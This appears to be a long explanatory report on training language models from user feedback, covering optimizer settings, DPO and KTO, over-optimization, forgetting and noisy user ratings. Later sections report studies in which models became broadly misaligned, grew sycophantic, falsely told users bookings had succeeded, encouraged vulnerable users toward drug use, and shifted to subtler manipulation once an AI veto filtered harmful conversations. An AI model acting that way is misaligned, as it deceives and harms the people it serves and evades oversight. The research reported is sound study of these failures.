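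Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its evidence is at least as strong as that behind several notes X has already published. The comparison covers support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. The note must also still qualify after one hostile rating of maximum weight is added, which limits the influence of a single opponent. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 that X had not. A broader sample of raters judged them about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had published. The rule would help minorities that nobody has noticed but do little for those that the other side votes down.

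Those minorities need a way to be heard that doesn't depend on votes. The pharmacists can name the correct dose and cite a source, and one report is enough if the provider has verified it. Colluders can match the pharmacists' clicks, but a false claim should fail the check. This works only for claims that somebody can verify, and the provider has to pay for the checking.

For matters of taste, personalization can give a minority what it wants without affecting other users. Some complaints are not purely matters of taste, such as those of blind users who find that a new answer format confuses their screen readers. The provider could count their votes separately and give them more weight on this question. It would then have to verify which users are blind, because the group is small enough for a few false accounts to change the result.

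## Experiments on step size and the KL penalty in training

After a provider combines its users' ratings, by a median or any other rule, it must decide how strongly to train on the result. Engineers control this through several settings, including the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. Some settings limit the effect of any one signal, while others limit how much the model can change in total.

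### The settings in a training run

In each training step, software takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each, and moves the model's parameters by the average gradient times the learning rate. A full pass through the data is called an epoch. With the simplest form of training, the total pull of one example is therefore proportional to

learning rate × epochs ÷ batch size.

Suppose a provider trains on only the twenty thumbs-down ratings, in a single batch, for ten epochs. Each rating's total weight in the updates is then 10/20 of the learning rate, or half. If the provider instead mixes the twenty into a million examples and makes one pass in batches of 1,000, each rating's weight is a thousandth of the learning rate, so the first method gives each rating 500 times as much weight.

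Most developers use the Adam optimizer, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that Adam's steps therefore don't depend on the scale of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. If a provider halves the whole loss because its evidence is weak, the steps stay about as large as before. To change the model less, the provider has to lower the learning rate, take fewer steps or add other data.

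Reinforcement learning often adds clipping. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the version used in PPO, a standard algorithm, which maximizes

min(qA, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

Here q is a word's new probability divided by its probability before the update, and A is how much better the answer scored than expected. With ε at 0.2, an example stops raising a rewarded word's probability once training has made the word 20 percent more likely. Clipping limits the change per update but not the total change, because the next update starts from the new probability. Ten updates could make the word about six times as likely.

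Developers can also keep the original weights fixed and train a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights. For a 5,000-by-5,000 weight matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 10,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million. The low rank restricts the directions in which the model can change, but the model can still move a long way in one direction.

Adding older data to the batches preserves old behavior more directly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a simplified model with one old behavior and one new one. In this model, supervised training on new examples alone eventually removes the old behavior completely. If old examples make up 30 percent of the data, the old behavior keeps a 30 percent share.

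Finally, the provider decides how often to use new feedback. A provider that collects 10,000 ratings a week can train on all of them at once or on about 60 every hour. If every update changes the model by the same amount, a rating has 168 times as much weight in an hourly update as in a weekly one.

| Setting | Effect on one signal | Effect on the total change |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Scales each use of the signal | Limits it only if the number of steps is fixed |
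| Epochs | Sets how often training uses the signal | More epochs allow more change |
| Batch size | A larger batch dilutes the signal | Little direct effect |
| Clipping | Limits its push within one update | No firm limit, because updates add up |
| KL penalty | No separate limit | Holds the model near the reference model |
| Adapter rank | No separate limit | Restricts the kinds of change more than the size |
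| Older data | Dilutes the signal | Preserves some old behavior |
| Time between updates | A longer wait puts more signals in each update | Fewer updates |

Cursor combines several of these measures. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the company updates all the model's parameters, never trains on the same prompt twice, and uses a KL term. It also leaves out a common step that divides the scores of several attempts at one task by their standard deviation. With that step, a trivial difference between two attempts, such as 0.50 versus 0.51, would affect training as much as a difference between 0 and 1.

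### What one rating does in DPO and KTO

DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss as

loss = −log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)]),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model and σ is the S-shaped Bradley–Terry curve. Let m be the amount by which training has already raised the log odds of w over l, compared with the reference model. The loss is then −log σ(βm), and the pair pushes the model toward w with a strength of

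β × σ(−βm).

At the start the two models are the same, so m is 0 and the strength is β/2. The strength falls as the model moves toward w. With β = 1, it drops to a tenth of β once the odds of w have risen ninefold. With β = 0.1, the odds have to rise by a factor of about 3.5 billion. A low β therefore makes the first gradient smaller, though Adam largely cancels that difference. It also lets one pair keep changing the model for much longer.

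Opposing votes stop m from growing indefinitely. If nine of ten pairs prefer the gentle answer and one prefers the blunt answer, m stops growing when σ(βm) reaches 0.9. A vote that nobody contradicts keeps increasing m, by smaller and smaller amounts, until the provider ends the training. Making the trained model the new reference model resets m to 0, so training on the same vote again counts it twice.

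KTO uses single thumbs ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues based it on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let r be log[π(y)/π₀(y)], which measures how much more likely the rated answer y has become, and let z be the KL divergence between the two models, which serves as the reference point. The loss, in the form *MR-Align* (2025) gives, is the average of λ − v over all ratings, with

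v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z)) for a thumbs-up,
v = λ_U × σ(β(z − r)) for a thumbs-down.

In each case, λ is the weight for that kind of rating. A rating pushes with a strength of λβs(1 − s), where s is the value of σ in the formula. This strength is greatest when r equals z and falls as r moves away from z in either direction.

KTO and DPO therefore weight dissenting feedback differently. Suppose β is 0.1 and other users' ratings have raised an answer's log probability to 22 above the reference point. In KTO, a thumbs-down on that answer then changes the model with 36 percent of its original strength. In DPO, a pair that contradicts the model by the same margin has 180 percent of its original strength. KTO reduces the influence of accidental clicks, but also that of the thirty pharmacists who noticed the wrong dose.

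The two λ weights matter when one kind of rating is rare. With 2,000 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, a provider has to weight each thumbs-down 100 times as heavily as each thumbs-up to give the two groups equal total weight. KTO can cope with such imbalance. Ethayarajh and colleagues used it to match DPO's performance even after discarding up to 90 percent of the positive examples. But equal weighting would give the 20 people who complained as much influence as the 2,000 who were content.

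### Over-optimization and the amount of data

Training a model to raise its reward model scores improves it at first but later makes it worse, because it begins to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimization. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their models weekly with new feedback. Korbak and colleagues report that average reward in that work rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. But a higher reward score doesn't guarantee that people like the answers better.

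To see when the two part ways, Gao and colleagues needed a true score as well as an estimated one. They copied the setup of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions, but used a large reward model in place of human raters. Its scores counted as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its choices between pairs of answers, and the researchers then optimized against the smaller models. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

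d(a − b × d) when they picked the best of n answers, and
d(a − b × log d) when they used reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. With invented values of 1 and 0.25, the first curve peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and returns to zero at 16, so a provider that stopped at 16 would have changed the model a great deal for no benefit.

More data raised the peak, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. To check whether the small datasets only needed more training steps, Gao and colleagues went over the data four times instead of once. This did not change the true reward, whereas four times as much data improved it substantially. By this measure, twenty ratings are far too few to train a reward model from scratch, however many epochs the provider runs, though they might still shift one already trained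 on a hundred thousand others.

Gao and colleagues found that, for a given KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward was the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty worked like stopping early, which a provider can do by taking fewer steps. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their other settings. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so training twice as long produced about four times the divergence. Reinforcement learning also produced far more KL divergence than picking the best of n answers, so a KL limit that suits one method can be wrong for another.

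The problem also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve for DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat formula for the effect of data quantity. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a provider has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the gain in true reward is at most

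s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the spread of rewards among possible answers and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so even a perfect reading of them can only identify the best of those. The best of many random draws from a bell curve improves with the square root of the logarithm of their number, which is very slow.

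The formula implies that K should grow with log M. A smaller K wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimization. Ignoring constants, going from 2,000 comparisons to 200,000 would justify raising K by about 60 percent, which would increase the gain by about 27 percent. If rewards follow a bell curve, K is proportional to 1/β², so β should fall by only about 20 percent. The rule from Huang, Zhan and colleagues, with β proportional to 1/√n, would cut it by 90 percent. The two rules use different penalties and assumptions, but their results differ so much that a provider can't treat either as a ready-made setting.

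Aouad and colleagues tested their formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the best gain, and about 95 percent when random noise reversed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the square root. The curve also shows no jump near 2,000 comparisons, which suggests that the earlier threshold was specific to Gao and colleagues' models or setup. Neither team has tested the relation with human raters, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new model on the rewards.

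### Repeated rounds of training

A deployed model usually goes through many rounds of feedback. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a small language model answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a larger reward model chose the better answer to each. They trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.0001).

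New rounds helped because each reward model was trained on the latest language model's answers. In the first round, the true reward collapsed at a KL divergence of about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive beyond that point. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained in every version.

Two choices made a large difference. The first was to train each reward model on the feedback from all rounds so far. This worked better than using the latest round or a sample of the same size, but each round took longer than the one before. The second was to restart the language model from the same original version each time. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's model, it over-optimized in the second round and never recovered, with an average true reward at or below zero in the third and fourth. Blending the previous model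 with its own starting point led to steady improvement but did not work as well as restarting.

Continuing from the latest model is risky because the KL penalty then measures distance from a model that has already moved. If four rounds each moved the model equally far in the same direction, the final KL divergence from the original would be about sixteen times that of one round. A provider that restarts from the original model limits the total divergence and can also leave out feedback it has since found to be dishonest. But as Wolf and colleagues note, restarting gives up any further gains that continued training might have brought.

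In the experiments by Wolf, Gao and Aouad and their colleagues, a single reward model simulated every rater. Two thousand comparisons therefore reflected one consistent set of preferences, so the experiments cannot show how many different people a provider needs to hear from.

None of these papers derives the learning rate, the number of epochs or β from the number of independent users. Gao and colleagues mostly kept PPO's default settings, and Wolf and colleagues took several of theirs from earlier work. Aouad and colleagues tie the KL limit to the amount of data, but they measure that by the number of comparisons, M, rather than the number of users. A provider could replace M with the effective sample size, which would be a reasonable guess, but none of the experiments tested it.

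### What the model forgets

Training a model to change one behavior can also make it worse at unrelated tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forgot under two kinds of training. They taught a 3-billion-parameter model mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Some versions learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers. Others learned by reinforcement learning on their own answers, with a reward for being correct and no KL penalty. At the same level of skill on the new task, the versions trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

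Suppose the old model gives a gentle answer about colds 10 percent of the time, using three wordings with probabilities of 6, 3 and 1 percent. Reinforcement learning that rewards any gentle answer would raise these to 60, 30 and 10 percent, keeping their proportions the same, and the KL divergence from the old model would be 2.3. If the provider instead trains the model to imitate a user's written correction that matches the third wording, that wording rises to 100 percent and the divergence is 4.6. The second model has moved farther from the old one, even though both now always answer gently.

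Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance, measured on the new task alone, predicted forgetting. They checked this most carefully on a small image classifier, where the KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight change explained 34 to 58 percent, depending on how they measured it. For the language models, KL explained 71 percent. A provider that wants to know how far an update has gone should therefore compare the model's answers before and after the update, because the size of the weight change doesn't reliably show how much damage was done.

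The source of the answers made the difference. When the researchers trained the small classifier on supervised examples designed to keep KL as low as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. In a separate test with the chemistry questions, a method that learned from good and bad answers written in advance behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Training with DPO on months of stored ratings has the same drawback, because many of the rated answers came from models no longer in use.

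Later experiments complicate the picture:

- *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two training runs whose outputs had drifted almost equally far. One model kept 83 percent of its earlier performance and the other 95 percent. The experiment was small and used a different measure of distance.
- *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that KL alone does not fully predict forgetting. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.
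- In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised training usually caused more forgetting, but one supervised model beat the reinforcement-learning models on a hard science benchmark. The example answers had come from a closely related model, which probably helped.

Providers that must learn from written corrections can also limit the damage by training toward a moving target that stays near the current model. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) uses this method to bound the KL change in each round. As with clipping, many small permitted changes can still add up to a large one.

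### Narrow training with broad effects

An update can be small by any of these measures and still affect answers on subjects that no user rated. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on incorrect advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Reinforcement learning with a reward for wrong answers had a similar effect, even though a reward is only a single number, much like a thumbs rating, and doesn't show the model how a malicious answer would sound.

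Wang and colleagues explain this with "personas", patterns of character that a model learns from its original training text. A model can get better at giving bad advice by behaving more like a character who would give it, and it can then pick up that character's other habits too. The researchers found an internal feature linked to toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it improved the misaligned models' behavior.

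In datasets of 6,000 examples, subtly wrong health advice caused mild misalignment when it made up 25 percent of the data, while insecure code had to make up 75 percent. The toxic feature became more active at 5 percent, before the tests detected any misbehavior. Twenty bad ratings among a million examples are far below these levels. But a provider might train a separate medical model on answers that users liked, and if a quarter of those answers were false reassurance, the mixture would resemble the one that caused mild misalignment. The resemblance is only partial because Wang and colleagues used a model to write their bad advice. Data written by people led to broad misalignment only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

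Smaller or slower updates do not reliably keep misalignment from spreading beyond the trained task. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports from earlier work that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that learned the task as well as the others while staying better aligned elsewhere. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* also describes a more promising approach from earlier work, which adds a KL term to keep fine-tuning narrow. It makes sense to compute the term on unrelated questions too, because a penalty measured only on answers about colds cannot detect a change in answers about money.

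The misalignment can be easy to reverse. When Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although some kinds of misbehavior remained above their original level.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust such reversals are. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) replies that matching the lengths removes the apparent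 immunity to further bad training but not the original misalignment. This is convincing, since Rao and colleagues reproduced the misalignment themselves. Their result is still a warning to providers that a model that looks repaired may have learned only a superficial feature of the corrections, such as their length.

A single test score can also fail to show which behaviors changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) measured separate behaviors in several models after fine-tuning on different datasets. The increase in deception was particularly consistent, but the size and kind of changes varied a great deal. The study trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of that variation may be due to chance.

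Feedback data can spread a bad habit even when it contains nothing objectionable. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined DPO datasets whose preferred and rejected answers came from different models. If the models differed in how sycophantic they were, training on seemingly neutral pairs could pass the sycophancy on. The study covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested sycophancy only in factual multiple-choice questions. It suggests pairing answers from models that are about equally sycophantic. A provider that asks users to choose between an old and a new version of its model is also collecting pairs from different models, so training on a vote about tone may also teach the model the winning version's other habits.

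## Experiments on learning from ordinary users

Real users are less consistent than the single AI model that simulated every rater in most of the experiments on step size. They thank an assistant for trying when it has failed, complain about correct answers, and approve of results they cannot check. They mean no harm, but a model trained on their reactions will learn their mistakes as well as their preferences.

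### How noisy natural feedback is

Researchers use the term "natural feedback" for reactions that users write unprompted during a conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* looked for it in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's users got free use of OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people compare models.

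This feedback is hard even to detect automatically. The researchers labeled every user message in 109 conversations by hand, then had GPT-4o-mini label the same messages. Only 61 percent of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found just 36 percent of the actual feedback.

Praise can also be misleading. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users tended to praise the model for answering improper requests. In the LMSYS data, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety rules and used praise as encouragement. In WildChat, however, the prompts that led to praise were on average the best written, so the meaning of praise varies between products.

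The study then trained small models on this feedback, with mixed results. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch, and Vicuna-7B learned from the rewrites of WildChat answers. On a test of short questions, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 after training on the rewrites that used the complaint and 6.38 after training on the others. On longer and more complex questions, it scored 23.4 after training on the rewrites that used the complaint and 28.0 after training on the others, compared with 26.0 before this training. One explanation the study offers is that the longer questions already specified what the user wanted, while training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes.

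Some complaints should never affect other users. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. If the provider trained the shared weights on that correction, other people might get vegan recipes they didn't ask for. The researchers had an AI model decide which complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it chose 47.9 percent. A human reviewer agreed with 86 percent of a sample of its decisions. By this estimate, about half of natural complaints are useful only for the conversation or person they came from.

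The other half can be valuable. When revising its answers, a large model resolved 89 percent of the issues if it was given the complaint and 70 percent if it was not. A small model resolved 53 percent with the complaint and 26 percent without it. In a separate test with planted errors, telling the models only that something was wrong helped, but a specific complaint helped more.

These figures need caution because an AI judge decided whether each revision had done what the user asked, which doesn't prove that the user was right. On the real conversations, the judge's decisions matched human labels only weakly, with an agreement score of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models also revised single answers and were not trained on them. But the study casts doubt on the evidence against natural feedback. When the large model fixed the problem only in the revision it made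 with the complaint, a second AI judge still preferred that revision just 34 percent of the time. An AI judge also scored Vicuna's answers, so part of Vicuna's apparent decline may be measurement error.

Meta makes limited use of user reactions in training its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them. The researchers trained separate models to predict five reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user replied within ten minutes. The data remained noisy even after extensive filtering, and they used only two of the predictions, for a thumbs-up and for a further reply, and only to select training examples. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. They also limited each character to 3 percent of the conversations in the data so that a few popular characters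 could not dominate it. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight released versions increased engagement, but that is a measure of how much people chatted and doesn't show whether the answers were good for them.

### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid sorting messages into praise and complaints. After the user replies, their software adds the reply to the original prompt, labels it as a future message that should guide the answer, and has the model reread the answer it already gave. The model computes how probable each token of that answer is now. If x is the conversation so far, o the user's reply and yᵢ the answer's ith token, the training signal for that token is

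Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens).

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely, in proportion to the signal's size. This is called self-distillation because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself.

In the earlier example, the model answered "YES, water is wet" when the user wanted only YES or NO. With invented probabilities, the signals after the user's objection might look like this:

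| Token | Probability at first | Probability given the objection | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.01 |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma, where the answer should have stopped, and the correct "YES" becomes slightly more likely. A thumbs-down would have penalized the whole answer, including the "YES".

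The size of the update depends on how much the user's reply changes the model's assessment of its answer. Once the model answers as it would after seeing the objection, the signal is zero, so the same objection from another user has almost no further effect.

To test the method on real users, Kleine Buening and colleagues took about 20,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they seemed to contain feedback. About 6,000 had no follow-up message, and the remaining 14,000 yielded about 50,000 replies to learn from. The table gives results for two sizes of Qwen3, an open model. The third column comes from 14,000 WildChat conversations picked at random.

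| Test | Qwen3-8B before | Selected conversations | Random conversations | Qwen3-4B before | Selected conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| Following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Hard math and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

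After training on the selected conversations, the only clear decline was a 1.2-point drop in math and coding for the smaller model. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, improved slightly or stayed the same. Training on random conversations produced smaller gains and lowered math and coding scores by 0.6 points. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the logs cut its score on general requests from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from copying those answers.

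Many user replies are unrelated to the previous answer. In one example, the model drafts an email and the user then asks for 27 times 4. The signals were close to zero for every token, so the model learned almost nothing from the change of subject. Sometimes they were slightly positive, which treats moving on as mild approval. That is reasonable if the user was satisfied but wrong if the user had given up. The researchers illustrated this with a few dozen examples and did not measure how often it happens.

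A mistaken user is a harder case. Suppose the model says that antibiotics don't cure colds, and the user replies, "That's wrong, they always work for me." If the reply barely changes the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its original answer, the signal is near zero. If the reply lowers the probability of "No" from 0.95 to 0.50, the signal for that word is −0.64, and training makes the correct answer less likely for the next person. A model that already defers too easily in conversation could therefore become more sycophantic toward all users, since they share the same weights. The mathematical argument for the method supports this concern, because it shows that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes the hidden reward of the user who replied, whether or not that user is right.

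The method also learns quickly from one person. In the test with a simulated user who liked concise, casual summaries, the adapted model won more than 85 percent of comparisons after 50 interactions, or about three updates of 16 interactions each. After 200 interactions it won more than 95 percent, and it did as well as, and sometimes better than, a model whose prompt described the user's tastes. By the formula in the previous section, each reply had only 2.5 times the weight it had in the WildChat training. The model changed so fast because every reply pulled it in the same direction. That speed is useful in one person's own copy of a model, but in shared weights the same 50 replies, if nothing diluted them, would change the style of everyone's summaries.

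The method cannot distinguish benign from adversarial signals, so Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model toward evasive, misleading or unsafe answers by interacting with it repeatedly. They suggest adding principles to the prompt the model uses when it rereads its answer, but did not test this.

### Lessons from polite failures

The WildChat experiment trained each model once, whereas *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied models that learn from their users every night. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted. A judge then chose the attempts worth learning from, and a small adapter was trained overnight to imitate them. There were 127 runs, which Kongsilp calls lives, and in most conditions they lasted from 14 days to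 a year.

Most of the experiments took place in WebShop, a simulated online store where the model has to find and buy a requested product. The first experiment compared judges by the model's average score, out of 100, on 50 separate test tasks.

| Judge | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23 |
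| No learning | 14 |

Models that judged themselves got better at first and then worse. When they did not have the user's words, they averaged 55 on day 7 and about half that on day 14. Kongsilp continued the experiment for a year with five models that did have the user's words. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and was 5 at the end of the year. Smaller learning steps did not prevent the decline. Kongsilp tried four adapter designs, including one that halved the learning rate every four days, and all four had declined by day 14.

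Kongsilp then used a separate small model as the judge, which read the user's request and reaction but never saw the attempt. The judge stayed frozen, so the learning model could not influence it. With simulated users who reacted plainly, this worked better than self-judging. Models with the separate judge averaged 40 on day 14, compared with 16 for models that judged themselves after hearing the user.

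The next simulated users behaved more like people, and some gave up politely. One had asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the user replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The judge gave this its top score, so the model learned from the failed attempt. In three of the five runs, the model learned from between one and three such attempts on the first night. By the next day, those runs scored between 0 and 3, and they never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

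One bad lesson could do this much damage because there were so few others. These models had at most six lessons on the first night, but each night's training ran for at least ten training steps. Each lesson also counted once for every step in the attempt it came from, so a failure that reached the 15-step limit could weigh about four times as much as a purchase that took three or four steps. When Kongsilp counted each lesson once and trained only after five new ones had accumulated, two of five lives still collapsed.

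A judge that rarely accepts failures can still choose many bad lessons if the model usually fails. Suppose a model fails 80 of 100 tasks, and the judge accepts 5 percent of the failures and 30 percent of the successes. It accepts four failures and six successes, so 40 percent of the lessons are wrong. Ten times as many tasks would produce 40 bad lessons and 60 good ones, which is the same share. If the model improves and fails only 20 of 100 tasks, the same judge accepts one failure and 24 successes, so 4 percent of the lessons are wrong. The judge's mistakes are therefore most dangerous early on, or on any subject where the model is still weak.

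Across 97 WebShop lives, the share of lessons that were failed attempts correlated at −0.81 with the score on day 14. Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Among the 20 lives with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

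These results may not carry over to a large commercial model. All the users were simulated, most conditions had only three to five lives, and the study has a single author, although the data and code are public. The skill was also simple, since the models mostly learned or forgot how to complete a purchase. They bought something in 19 percent of the test tasks before training, 99 percent after training on true outcomes, and 4 percent when they collapsed. A large model's knowledge of medicine might be harder to disrupt.

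Kongsilp's third version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and thanks for the effort did not count as one. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0 percent of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8 percent for the second version. The test was not fully independent, because Kongsilp's instructions for labeling the training data included an example almost identical to the loafers customer's farewell. Four of the five lives using this judge scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from one farewell that the judge had misclassified.

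### When users cannot see the result

Distinguishing politeness from approval does not help if the approval is sincere but mistaken. In Kongsilp's last experiment, the model worked in customer service, where it had to change bookings and orders in a database that the customer could not see. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customers. One customer asked the model to cancel all upcoming flights. The model did not complete the task, but the customer ended the conversation with "That is all I needed." The judge correctly concluded that the customer was satisfied, so the model learned from the failed attempt as if it had succeeded.

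About 80 percent of the lessons in this experiment were failures for which customers had thanked the model. Over 30 days of learning from customers, the larger model's success rate on all test tasks fell from 23 to 4 percent. Customer feedback did not cause all of this decline, since the rate also fell to 13 percent when the model learned only from true successes. With three lives in each group, the difference between 4 and 13 percent could be chance. The damage was clearer on airline tasks, where the models that learned from true outcomes ended at 35 percent and those that learned from customers ended at 2 percent.

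Before any training, Kongsilp had also checked how well the customers' approval matched the true outcome. The judge found clear approval after 50 percent of completed retail tasks and 6 percent of failed ones, but after 6 percent of completed airline tasks and 30 percent of failed ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing approval would multiply the estimated odds of success by about eight in retail and by one fifth in airline service. One likely reason for the airline result is that some tasks required the model to refuse the customer's request. The rates are rough because they rest on only 34 approvals. But if approval really is more common after failures, a provider that treats it as a sign of success will become more confident in the wrong conclusion as it collects more feedback.

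Real users make shared errors of this kind when a chatbot tells them what they want to believe. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, most often because the model had flattered users by confirming what they already thought. Few users clearly adopted a false belief and acted on it, but most who did kept believing it, so waiting for a later complaint would not have corrected those errors. Other users immediately regretted sending personal messages that the model had drafted, so their next reaction could have been useful feedback.

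### When a few users reward harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether misleading feedback from only a small group of users is enough to make a model harmful. They had an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open model, talk with simulated users who gave it thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, they trained the model on these ratings with KTO and repeated the process with the new model.

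In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described temptations such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage users to give in. At first, every user in these tests rewarded such answers. The researchers considered this unrealistic for therapy-like conversations, so they reduced the share of these vulnerable users to 2 percent. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while still giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice.

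Averaging over users does not prevent this, because a language model can behave differently whenever something in the text suggests what kind of person is writing. The 98 percent would outvote the rest only if one score decided how the model treated everybody. In 100,000 conversations, 2,000 would come from vulnerable users, and these would supply nearly all the evidence about how to answer people who write as they do. Limiting each person to one vote would not change that. The model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so those tests did not reveal the problem.

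The researchers hoped that outside annotators could keep the model from learning harmful behavior by vetoing some of the training conversations. In place of annotators, they used another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to discard conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded but began to talk users out of the trip, which the veto was less likely to catch. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, a workshop version of the study, concluded that vetoes can make harmful behavior more sophisticated and harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did not help much in the therapy setting, even at 75 percent of the mix, but it improved the model's scores on the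 standard tests, which could have hidden the problem.

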